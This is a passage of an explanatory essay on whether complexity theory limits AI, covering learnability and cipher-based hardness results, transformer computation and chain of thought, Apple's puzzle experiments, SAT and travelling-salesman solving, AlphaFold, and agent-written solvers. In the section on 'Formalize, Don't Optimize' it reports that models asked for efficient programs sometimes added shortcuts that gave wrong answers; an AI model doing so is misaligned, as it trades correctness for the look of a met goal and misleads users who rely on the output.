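The step from theorem to forecast therefore fails, because the theorem isn't about human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks a proof of the opposite is conceivable but would face serious obstacles. It would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to show that no inductive bias, meaning a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits human behaviour. Every learning method has such biases, and one with the right biases can succeed where a blind search would take far too long. Convolutional neural networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same small features everywhere in an image.

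A weaker claim in the paper still holds. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs a method that is bound to find it, and nobody has shown that they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. The forecasts described earlier don't depend on such a proof, because they estimate how likely something is by a given date, mostly based on trends.

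### Ciphers as unlearnable patterns

The post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. Its argument is that the theory's results mostly concern how fully general methods behave in the limit. But some results on learning concern typical examples rather than the worst ones, and they apply to patterns that are very simple to describe.

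Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published the best-known of these theorems in 1989, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. They started from public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore produce an unlimited supply of correct examples for a learning program by encrypting random messages and recording each encrypted version with the last bit of the original. The rule for the program to learn is "given this encrypted message, produce the last bit of the original".

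Anyone who has the key can easily follow the rule, but a program that learned it from the examples would be able to decrypt messages without the key. Even predicting the last bit correctly slightly more than half the time would be enough to break a cipher like RSA, because known techniques can use that small advantage to recover the whole message. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can learn the rule, however many examples it has.

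Kearns and Valiant then showed that rules of this kind fit into three very simple families of programs: formulas built from "and", "or" and "not"; finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time; and neural networks with only a few layers. If certain ciphers are secure, no efficient method can learn every member of even one of these families. This holds even if the method can express what it has learned as any kind of program.

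This is a stronger reason for pessimism than the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, because it describes particular patterns that a machine couldn't learn. But to use it against human-level AI, one would have to show that human skills contain such patterns. The families also have many members that are easy to learn, such as the formula "it is raining and I have no umbrella", which belongs to the same family as the decryption rules. The decryption rules are unlearnable because someone designed them to hide a key from anyone who looks at the examples.

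Most of what people can do was not designed to be hidden, and people learned much of it. A child picks up a language in a few years from hearing a limited amount of speech, and an apprentice learns a trade by watching and practising. The human brain can therefore learn such skills from a feasible amount of experience. If the brain is a computer in the sense discussed earlier, an efficient method for learning them exists.

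One odd exception that Guerzhoy discusses is encrypting messages with a one-time pad, a list of random digits used once and kept secret. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages from the original ones, so human behaviour does include something unlearnable. But another person couldn't predict them without the pad either. To match people at this task, a machine only needs to encrypt messages equally well, which it can do with its own pad. Learning the method would be much easier if the examples included the intermediate steps, or if the machine already had a program for it.

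The human brain starts with inductive biases that make some things, like language, much easier to learn. Those biases may be what is hard to find, which would bring back Kalai's suggestion in another form.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Evolution, a physical process with no understanding, produced human minds on only one planet in a few billion years. It therefore seems that producing them can't be impossibly hard.

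Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, poses a dilemma for people who think that human minds are physical. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, then, since such creatures exist, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, an unpopular position that some experts hold, than to believe in the unlikely event.

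The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which follows from his own criticism of van Rooij and colleagues. A problem can be intractable in general while the instance that matters is easy. Evolution only had to find a mind that worked in the environments our ancestors lived in, not one to fit every conceivable pattern of behaviour, and that requires neither P = NP nor a miracle. We therefore can't use evolution's success to settle anything about P and NP, or general hardness results to show that evolution was lucky.

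Evolution may still have been lucky for other reasons. Guerzhoy mentions a possible selection effect. If human-level intelligence evolved on only one in a trillion trillion suitable planets, anyone wondering about the question would still live on one of the planets where it had evolved. We would see that evolution had succeeded whether that was easy or extremely hard, so we can infer little about the odds from its success.

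In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found that this argument only weakens the case from evolution, because some of the evidence lies outside our own line of descent. Octopuses and crows show memory, learning and problem-solving, although the last ancestor that octopuses share with us was a simple animal that lived over half a billion years ago. Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, so the abilities of these other animals suggest that a good part of the route to human intelligence is not extremely improbable. There is no such evidence for abilities that only humans have, such as full language, so the last part of the route could still have required extraordinary luck.

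Even if evolution needed no luck to produce human intelligence, it doesn't support a particular date for human-level machines. A search that takes a planet several billion years is finite, and it may be "tractable" in the theorist's sense, but no company could repeat it. Unlike evolution, engineers can aim at a goal, copy designs from one system to another and train machines on the recorded output of billions of people. How much these advantages help is an empirical question that complexity theory doesn't answer. The argument from evolution is a fairly good reply to claims of impossibility but a weak basis for a forecast of a few years or decades.

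### How much a language model can compute

The second kind of theorem is about running a model rather than finding one. A large language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the string and repeats. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which compares every token in the string with every other one. For N tokens, each represented as a list of d numbers, these comparisons take about N² × d operations.

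Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the fact that the amount of computation a language model performs depends on the length of the text, not on how difficult the question is. They ran a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any input of 17 tokens, whether the input asked it to explain renewable energy or to find a number that satisfies an equation. They argue that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than the model performs.

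Their theorem is that a language model, or an "agent" that uses one to act on its own, will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt. They cite the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s and which guarantees that more time lets computers solve some problems they can't solve with less. Tasks they place beyond the limit include listing every string of a given length, multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers) and confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work, because checking a task is often harder than doing it.

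A single pass through a transformer does a limited amount of work, but the theorem doesn't follow from this, as the paper's example of matrix multiplication shows. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the school method takes a million multiplications. The matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that spells them out has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² is at least 400 million. A single pass therefore involves hundreds of times as many operations as the task requires. The model might still multiply the matrices incorrectly, but counting steps can't show that it will.

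The 20-city example has a different problem. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker can't use shortcuts and must compare the route with every other one. No person could do that either, so the example doesn't show that machines fall short of people. Many answers, such as the host's guest list, are also much easier to check than to find.

Sikka and Sikka also use "hallucinate" in an unusual sense, which includes cases where the model's answer is correct but the model didn't carry out the computation the task describes. A person who recognises that the answer to a sum must be even and picks the only even option would be hallucinating in this sense. Forecasts of what machines will be able to do depend on whether their answers are good enough, so a theorem that counts some correct answers as failures is of limited help in making those forecasts.

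Other theorems reach a similar-sounding conclusion from Turing's work on what can be computed at all. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used a diagonal argument. It starts with a numbered list of all possible language models and a numbered list of questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this kind of result but disputes its practical importance. Even if a model must fail on some questions, enough good training data can make the chance that anyone asks one of them as small as we like. The diagonal argument doesn't establish how often such questions come up, so it can't show by itself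 that models will be too unreliable to do human work.

### Writing out intermediate steps

The main reply to Sikka and Sikka is that a language model doesn't have to answer after one pass. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 generate a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token in the chain takes another pass, which can use the tokens already generated. By Sikka and Sikka's own count, each new token takes at least N² × d operations. If the chain has as many tokens as the prompt, the model therefore performs at least N³ × d operations, which is more than enough for the n³ tasks that the theorem is meant to exclude.

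Performing many operations is not enough if they are the wrong ones. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal addressed this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They had shown earlier that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, because its fixed number of layers lets it do many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence.

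The shell game shows why that matters. A ball lies under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping the cups. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the next classes up. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can track the ball through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. But a transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs to make only one simple update at a time.

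Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much more a transformer can compute as the chain gets longer. If the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, which is enough for the shell game. If the number may grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can in principle solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

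Sikka and Sikka anticipated the appeal to reasoning models and gave two reasons to doubt it. The first is that each step still has the same computational limit, and a single step might need more computation than that. But programmers routinely break long computations into tiny steps, and any polynomial-time algorithm can be broken up this way. The second is that models don't have enough room to write out the steps that many complex tasks need. This is a fair point about particular models and tasks, but developers can give models more room, at extra expense.

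Merrill and Sabharwal's chain-of-thought theorem removes one argument that language models will fail, but gives little reason to expect them to succeed. It shows that suitable transformers exist, in an idealised form whose numerical precision improves slightly as inputs get longer. It doesn't show that training will find them. Guerzhoy, who sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they invoke, finds that surprisingly many depend on this question of what models can learn, even when they seem to be about what models can compute.

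External tools further weaken the argument from bounded computation. A model asked to multiply two huge matrices can write a five-line program and run it on an ordinary computer. The model only has to produce the short program, and the transformer no longer limits the number of steps in the multiplication. Most agents can do this, so a limit on the model's internal computation isn't a limit on what the agent can do. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they list systems that combine language models with more rigorous methods among the promising ways forward. Tasks that take exponential time remain infeasible with tools, but they are also infeasible for people with computers.

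### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka cite one experiment to support their view of reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 1,023 for 10. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

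The Apple team tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and compared some of them with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy dropped sharply at around 8 discs and was close to zero by 10. The reasoning models also began to write less working as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

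Many readers took this as evidence of a basic limit on such systems. Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models had to write out every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and that they sometimes stopped because the list was getting too long, not because they were unable to continue. He also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The Apple team had included such cases and counted failures to solve them as errors. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote one easily.

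Lawsen later said that his paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but anyone can confirm that the river instances are unsolvable. The objection about length is less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for 10 discs takes about 10,000 tokens, and a model wouldn't reach the limit until about 13 discs unless it also went through the moves in its working. The successful programs don't show much ingenuity either, since the standard one appears in many textbooks.

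The accumulation of occasional errors is a more mundane explanation for a good part of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will finish 31 moves without a mistake about 73 percent of the time, 255 moves about 8 percent of the time and 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 attempts. On a graph of accuracy against the number of discs, performance appears to drop suddenly, even though the model's ability to choose a move hasn't changed. Other findings, such as the models writing less as the puzzles got harder, need a different explanation.

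Computational complexity doesn't explain the pattern of failures well. One of the models was nearly perfect at the 31 moves for 5 discs but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in only 11. The Tower of Hanoi takes exponential time only because its solution has so many moves. Each move is easy to choose. The smallest disc moves every other turn, always in the same direction, and each turn in between uses the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A person who knows this rule could in principle solve the puzzle for any number of discs, but would probably make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. The Apple experiment didn't test people, so it can't show whether the models did worse than a human would have.

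Later experiments on the same puzzles support parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length. The models still ran into trouble at around 8 discs, so the failures weren't simply due to the token limit. On the river puzzle, however, the models handled more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable instances. (These need a boat for at least four, which makes the puzzle much more repetitive.)

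Meyerson and colleagues then addressed the accumulation of mistakes in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs into its 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of a small model the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. They asked several times and accepted an answer only when it led the alternatives by enough votes. The system completed the sequence without an error. The researchers had supplied the rule and the division into steps, so this doesn't show that a model could have planned the work by itself. But each model call did only a small, fixed amount of computation, and together the calls completed a task that Sikka and Sikka had cited as an example of what such models can't do.

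## Worst cases, typical cases and good-enough answers

Even if no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly, a machine can still do well on it if the instances it meets are easy or if an answer slightly worse than the best is good enough. Gwern lists both among the ways around a hardness result, along with changing the task itself. For example, a warehouse can paint lines on the floor so that its robots can always determine their position.

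### Where the hard formulas are

Random 3-SAT shows how much the instances of one problem can differ. To make an instance, a computer picks three guests at random for each rule and tosses a coin for each guest to decide whether the rule lists that guest as coming or staying away. The most important property of an instance is its ratio of rules to guests, or clauses to variables in the field's terms. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) explain in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that there is a threshold at about 4.267. Almost every large instance well below it has a solution, and almost every one well above it has none.

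Difficulty peaks at about the same ratio. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran MiniSat, a standard solver, on formulas with 75 variables and counted how often it had to guess. The count peaked sharply at a ratio near 4.26. As with the puzzles that Franco and colleagues gave people, the hardest instances have an intermediate number of rules. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, and after a wrong guess the solver may make many more before it reaches a contradiction.

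A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the threshold. A random guest list breaks a given rule only if all three alternatives fail, which has a probability of 1/8. With n guests and r rules per guest, there are 2ⁿ lists and rn rules, so the average number of lists that obey every rule is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn). This average shrinks towards zero as n grows if r is above about 5.19. The real threshold is lower because a minority of rule sets allow very many lists and pull the average up. With 100 guests and 4.267 rules per guest, the average is about 228,000 lists, yet many rule sets allow none.

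A threshold alone doesn't make a problem hard. Random formulas with two alternatives per rule also have a threshold, at a ratio of 1, and that version of SAT is in P. The region above the 3-SAT threshold is only relatively easy. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, the usual kind of solver needs exponentially many steps to show that a typical formula has no solution, though the exponential grows more slowly when there are more rules.

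Anyone testing a human or machine solver therefore has to choose the instances carefully. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) points out that a program can often guess the right answer just by counting the constraints, unless the instances come from the narrow band around the threshold.

### How a SAT solver learns from conflicts

Most formulas that people want to solve aren't random. Engineers use SAT to check whether two circuit designs always behave alike, or to find compatible versions of software packages. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) says that modern solvers can handle such formulas with millions of variables and clauses. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* notes that AI researchers now treat SAT as a standard example of a problem that can be solved quickly, and translate other problems into it to use these solvers.

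Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose that a long list of dinner rules includes these three:

- If Anna and Dan come, Eve comes.
- If Dan and Eve come, Gus comes.
- If Anna and Eve come, Gus stays away.

Each is an ordinary SAT rule with three alternatives. The first, for example, is "Anna stays away, or Dan stays away, or Eve comes". The solver might proceed as follows:

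1. It guesses that Anna comes. No rule forces anything yet, so it also guesses that Felix comes, and then that Dan comes.
2. It works out the consequences. Because Anna and Dan come, Eve must come. Because Dan and Eve come, Gus must come. But because Anna and Eve come, Gus must stay away, which is a contradiction.
3. It traces the contradiction back to its cause. The conflicting demands on Gus arose from Anna, Dan and Eve, and Eve was coming only because of Anna and Dan. Felix had nothing to do with it.
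4. It adds a new rule: Anna stays away or Dan stays away.
5. It goes back to the guess about Anna, drops the guesses about Felix and Dan, and applies the new rule, which now forces Dan to stay away.

A simpler program would undo only its last guess, so it would run into the same contradiction again after reversing its choice about Felix, or about any other guest who had nothing to do with the contradiction. The new rule prevents this and excludes a quarter of all guest lists, which is about 3 × 10²⁹ if there are 100 guests. Real solvers learn thousands of rules a second. They restart often but keep much of what they have learned, and they tend to guess about variables that were involved in recent conflicts. If the formula has no solution, the learned rules eventually contradict each other, and they form a proof that a separate program can check.

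This works well when many consequences depend on only a few variables, which is common in formulas that come from circuits and software. Nobody has a complete theory of which formulas suit it. It works poorly on random formulas near the threshold, where several hundred variables can be too many for it to handle if the formula has no solution.

Contrived formulas can be just as hard. The pigeonhole formulas described earlier need only a couple of dozen holes to defeat a plain clause-learning solver. Rules about odd and even numbers cause similar trouble. Suppose that exactly one of Anna and Ben comes, exactly one of Ben and Clara, and exactly one of Anna and Clara. The three rules add up to three attendances, but each person is counted twice, so the total must be even and the rules can't all hold. A solver can refute this tiny example at once, but Green and colleagues note that larger sets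 of such rules can force clause-learning solvers to write exponentially long proofs. This difficulty is specific to the method, because Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the school method for simultaneous equations, solves the same rules in polynomial time, although it can't deal with other kinds of rules.

### Travelling salesman records

In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues finished proving that they had the shortest tour of 85,900 points that a laser had to visit to make a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. A heuristic did the easier half of the work, which was finding a very short tour. To prove that no tour was shorter, their program, Concorde, first solved a relaxed version of the problem, in which a tour may use half of one link between points and half of another. The best relaxed answer can't be longer than the best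 real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The program then raised the bound by repeatedly adding constraints that every real tour satisfies but the current relaxed answer doesn't. When it ran out of useful constraints, it split the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't. The proof was complete once the bound reached the length of the tour. The whole computation would have taken a single processor about 136 years.

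The number of cities in a travelling salesman problem is a poor guide to how long the solver Concorde takes to find the shortest route. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed maps with only 200 cities on which Concorde needs several days, more than a million times longer than it needs for an ordinary map of that size.

Someone who doesn't need a proof of optimality can tackle much larger problems. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the best possible by 2007. Heuristics for finding such tours usually start with any reasonable tour, remove a few legs and reconnect the pieces in a shorter way, and repeat until they find no more improvements. The lower bound from a relaxed problem shows how far the result could be from the best tour, even though nobody knows the best tour.

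Some algorithms guarantee in advance how good their answer will be. If a direct trip between two cities is never longer than a detour, a program can quickly find a tour at most twice as long as the shortest one. It starts by finding the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from that tour leaves a network that still connects them. Walking all the way round the network uses each road twice, and skipping cities already visited never lengthens the walk. Nicos Christofides improved the guarantee to one and a half times the shortest tour in 1976, and the best general guarantee today is only very slightly better. For cities on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, though the running time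 rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

Christofides' algorithm could in theory produce a tour 50 percent longer than the shortest one, about a thousand times the gap on the world tour. Such guarantees have to hold for every possible map, so they can greatly overstate the error on the maps people use.

### When good approximation is also hard

For some problems, even a rough answer is hard to find in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is one if the distances can be arbitrary numbers. The proof starts with a network of n points and the question of whether a round trip along its links can visit each point once, which is one of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems. Linked points are set a distance of 1 apart, and unlinked points 1,000n apart. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n. If not, every tour has to use an unlinked pair and is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm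 that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour could therefore be used to decide whether the round trip exists, so guaranteeing a tour within that factor is NP-hard. The same argument works for a factor of a million.

Johan Håstad proved a more surprising limit for SAT in 1997. Suppose the host settles for satisfying as many rules as she can. If each rule has three alternatives about three different guests, she can toss a coin for each guest, and each rule will have an 87.5 percent chance of holding. A simple refinement of this method guarantees that at least 87.5 percent of the rules hold. Håstad showed that guaranteeing any fixed percentage above that, such as 88, is NP-hard, even if the host knows that some guest list obeys all the rules.

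Other NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate. For the knapsack problem, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a packing within 1 percent of the best value, or within any other fixed percentage. We therefore can't tell from NP-hardness alone whether a nearly optimal answer to a task can be found efficiently.

Håstad's theorem also concerns the worst case, so a solver may still satisfy well over 7/8 of the rules in the formulas it is given in practice. On random formulas near the threshold, simple programs that repeatedly change one variable at a time usually satisfy all but a tiny fraction of the rules. For hardness to block a machine in practice, typical instances have to be hard and an approximate answer has to be useless. Cryptographers look for such problems, but few everyday tasks have both properties.

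### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In an essay that Gwern criticises, Naam included some important cases of protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems he expected to slow AI down. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

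The formal hardness results concern simplified models. In the best-known one, each amino acid either avoids water or doesn't, and the chain has to lie on a grid. The task is to fold the chain so that as many of the water-avoiding amino acids as possible are next to each other. In 1998, two groups of researchers proved that this task is NP-hard, one for a flat grid and the other for a three-dimensional one.

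In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein structures in a blind international contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. Its typical error along the backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind later published more than 200 million predicted structures.

AlphaFold did this without solving the NP-hard problem or searching for the fold with the lowest energy. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. An instance of the grid problem contains no such clues.

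Natural proteins are also unlikely to be worst cases. Many fold by themselves within seconds. If a chain encoded a very hard instance, it would probably get stuck in a poor fold long before it reached the best one. A protein that took a different shape each time would be little use to an organism, so evolution favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably. If a natural protein does settle into a shape that doesn't have the lowest energy, AlphaFold has to predict that shape.

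Much of the biological problem remains open. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the protein gets there. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and it usually gives only one shape for proteins that switch between several. In human proteins, its predictions had high confidence for the positions of only 58 percent of the amino acids, partly because some stretches have no fixed shape. But the proofs about grids didn't predict these weaknesses or AlphaFold's success.

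### Language models that search by themselves

A language model can get very different results on an NP-hard problem depending on whether it works through the instance itself, writing out its reasoning, or leaves the search to an ordinary computer by writing a program or calling an existing solver.

Models that do the searching themselves can solve only small instances. Hazra and colleagues turned random 3-SAT formulas with at most ten variables into puzzles about ordering food for a group of fussy eaters. Ten variables allow only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. Near the threshold, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only about 10 percent of the puzzles. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did better on the hard puzzles than the others did on the easy ones, and its written reasoning resembled a search with backtracking.

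Zhang and colleagues tested larger formulas and newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025. Many models called nearly every formula satisfiable, which can look accurate if most of the formulas are. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found the same bias. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, called 88.3 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues therefore used pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, and gave credit only if the model was right about both. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this test, and tossing a coin scores 25 percent on average.

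GPT-5 scored 79 percent on formulas with 25 variables. With 50 variables it scored 35 percent, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time, so the score presumably covers only those runs. It did much better on formulas with two alternatives per rule, even with 50 variables, so the length of the formula wasn't the main obstacle. Like the people in the experiments described earlier, the models make more mistakes on problems that are harder for algorithms. But MiniSat, a solver from the early 2000s, easily solved all of these formulas, and the researchers used it to mark the answers.

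### Language models that write or call solvers

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on writing programs for pairs of similar problems, one NP-complete and the other in P. In one pair, the NP-complete problem was to colour a network with three colours, and the problem in P was to colour it with two. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and its program had to pass every test. On average, the models succeeded on 35.4 percent of the NP-complete problems and 63.8 percent of the problems in P. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 68.4 and 94.4 percent.

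Most of the failures weren't due to slow programs, even though this gap looks like an effect of computational hardness. On the NP-complete problems, only 22.7 percent of the failed tests ran out of time. The rest crashed or gave wrong answers, and nearly half of all crashes came from broken or cut-off code. Sayeedi and colleagues also point out that allowing ten times as long raised the success rate only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent. This is weaker evidence, because a program that takes 2ⁿ steps could handle only about three more variables in that time. Familiarity probably explains part of the gap too. When the researchers removed the textbook phrasing, success fell by 29.6 points on the problems in P and by 19.5 points on the NP-complete ones, which narrowed the gap.

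A model can leave the search to an existing solver instead of writing its own. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs that did their own search with ones that only described the problem to Google's solver OR-Tools. On 4,577 instances of 100 problems, using the solver raised the share of correct answers from 63 to 70 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, from 61 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29 to 44 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Asking the models to make their programs efficient brought little gain in speed and sometimes led them to add shortcuts that gave wrong answers. With the solver, this request cut DeepSeek's share of correct answers from 44 to 37 percent but made almost no difference to the other two.

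Models can also combine existing methods. In *HeurAgenix* (2025), GPT-4o chose which heuristics from a set to apply as it built each tour. On seven standard maps with 100 to 225 cities, it found the shortest tour four times, and its other tours were at most 1.3 percent longer. Tours from OR-Tools, a general-purpose tool, were 2.6 to 12.7 percent longer than the shortest. GPT-4o did not beat the specialised solver Concorde, which finds the shortest tour on most maps of this size in seconds or minutes.

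Agents that can run, test and rewrite their own programs have done better still. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*. In the job-shop problem, each job must visit a series of machines in a fixed order, each machine handles one job at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The main instance had 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. The longest job alone takes 522,298 units of time, so no schedule can be shorter. The best previously published schedule, from the commercial solver OptalCP, took 533,080.

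An agent running Claude Opus 5 first wrote several conventional programs, which didn't get below 592,000. It then found that the machines were idle about 90 percent of the time, while the jobs hardly ever waited. So it fixed a target finishing time, gave every step a time window that would meet the target, and allowed two jobs to use a machine at once. Its new program removed these clashes one by one and lowered the target each time it succeeded. The agent reached 527,000 in under two hours, for about $10. The researchers later ran the same program for half an hour on 16 processor cores and got 525,515, 0.62 percent above the lower bound.

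The program also worked unchanged on the nine other instances of the same kind. With equal time on the same computer, its schedules were on average 0.53 percent above the lower bound, compared with 3.79 and 3.30 percent for two leading commercial solvers. On two instances it reached the bound, which proves those schedules are optimal. These instances were very large, but they had a lot of slack that the standard methods didn't exploit. Agents did less well on other problems. Only two of ten sessions on another scheduling instance beat the best known result, and on one set of problems with transport robots a commercial solver did better than the agent's program.

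Results on SAT are similar. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) reports that an agent improved five solvers from 2024 until they beat the winners of the 2025 SAT Competition. Green and colleagues had agents write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. On formulas the agents hadn't seen, the new solvers were faster than the best of four competition winners in 121 families. On average they were about five times faster, including the time to check their answers. Green and colleagues also built a general solver from more than a hundred early versions. It won one track of the 2026 competition, though another solver won overall.

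One of these specialised solvers recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsolvable by comparing the number of rooks with the number of rows. People use this kind of higher-level pattern on the pigeonhole formulas, but ordinary solvers miss it. Specialisation also makes the solvers fragile. In the worst case, one scored about 10,000 times worse than the standard solvers because its test included a formula with renamed variables and reordered rules, and the agent had seen no example of that.

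Agents now create their own heuristics for scheduling and SAT, which neither Lighthill nor Sutherland could see how to achieve in 1973. However, Green and colleagues found that their agents combined published methods rather than inventing new algorithms. The agents also had feedback that many human tasks don't provide, because a computer could check and time every answer, which showed whether each change had helped.

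## Playing a game well and solving it

Board games also score every attempt automatically, because the rules settle who has won, and they have given AI some of its best-known successes. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, even though chess generalised to boards of n by n squares is provably hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, and its complete problems are at least as hard as anything else in it. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the complete ones have none either. Unlike the hardness of SAT, which is assumed, this result is proven and would hold even if P = NP.

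### Growing boards and fallible opponents

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem is about deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on a board of any size. The number of pieces grows with the board, and an algorithm has to be right about every position, including contrived ones that no sensible game would reach. Ordinary chess has a 64-square board and a finite number of positions, so in principle a table listing the best move in each position would allow perfect play without calculation. Nobody could build that table today, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, which describes only how the difficulty grows with board size.

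The proof also omits chess's fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, a game on an n-by-n board can't last exponentially long, and a computer can analyse it using only a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists expect such problems to need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

The most important difference for forecasts is that the theorem concerns perfect play, while a program only has to beat its opponent. A program that makes one serious mistake per game will usually beat a person who makes three.

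### Solved games

Solving a game means establishing the result of perfect play by both sides. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result but not how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and exactly one of them always succeeds. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy too, since an extra stone never hurts. They can't both win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. Nobody knows what it is on large boards. A game is weakly solved if we also have a workable strategy from the opening position, and strongly solved if we know the result of every position that can arise.

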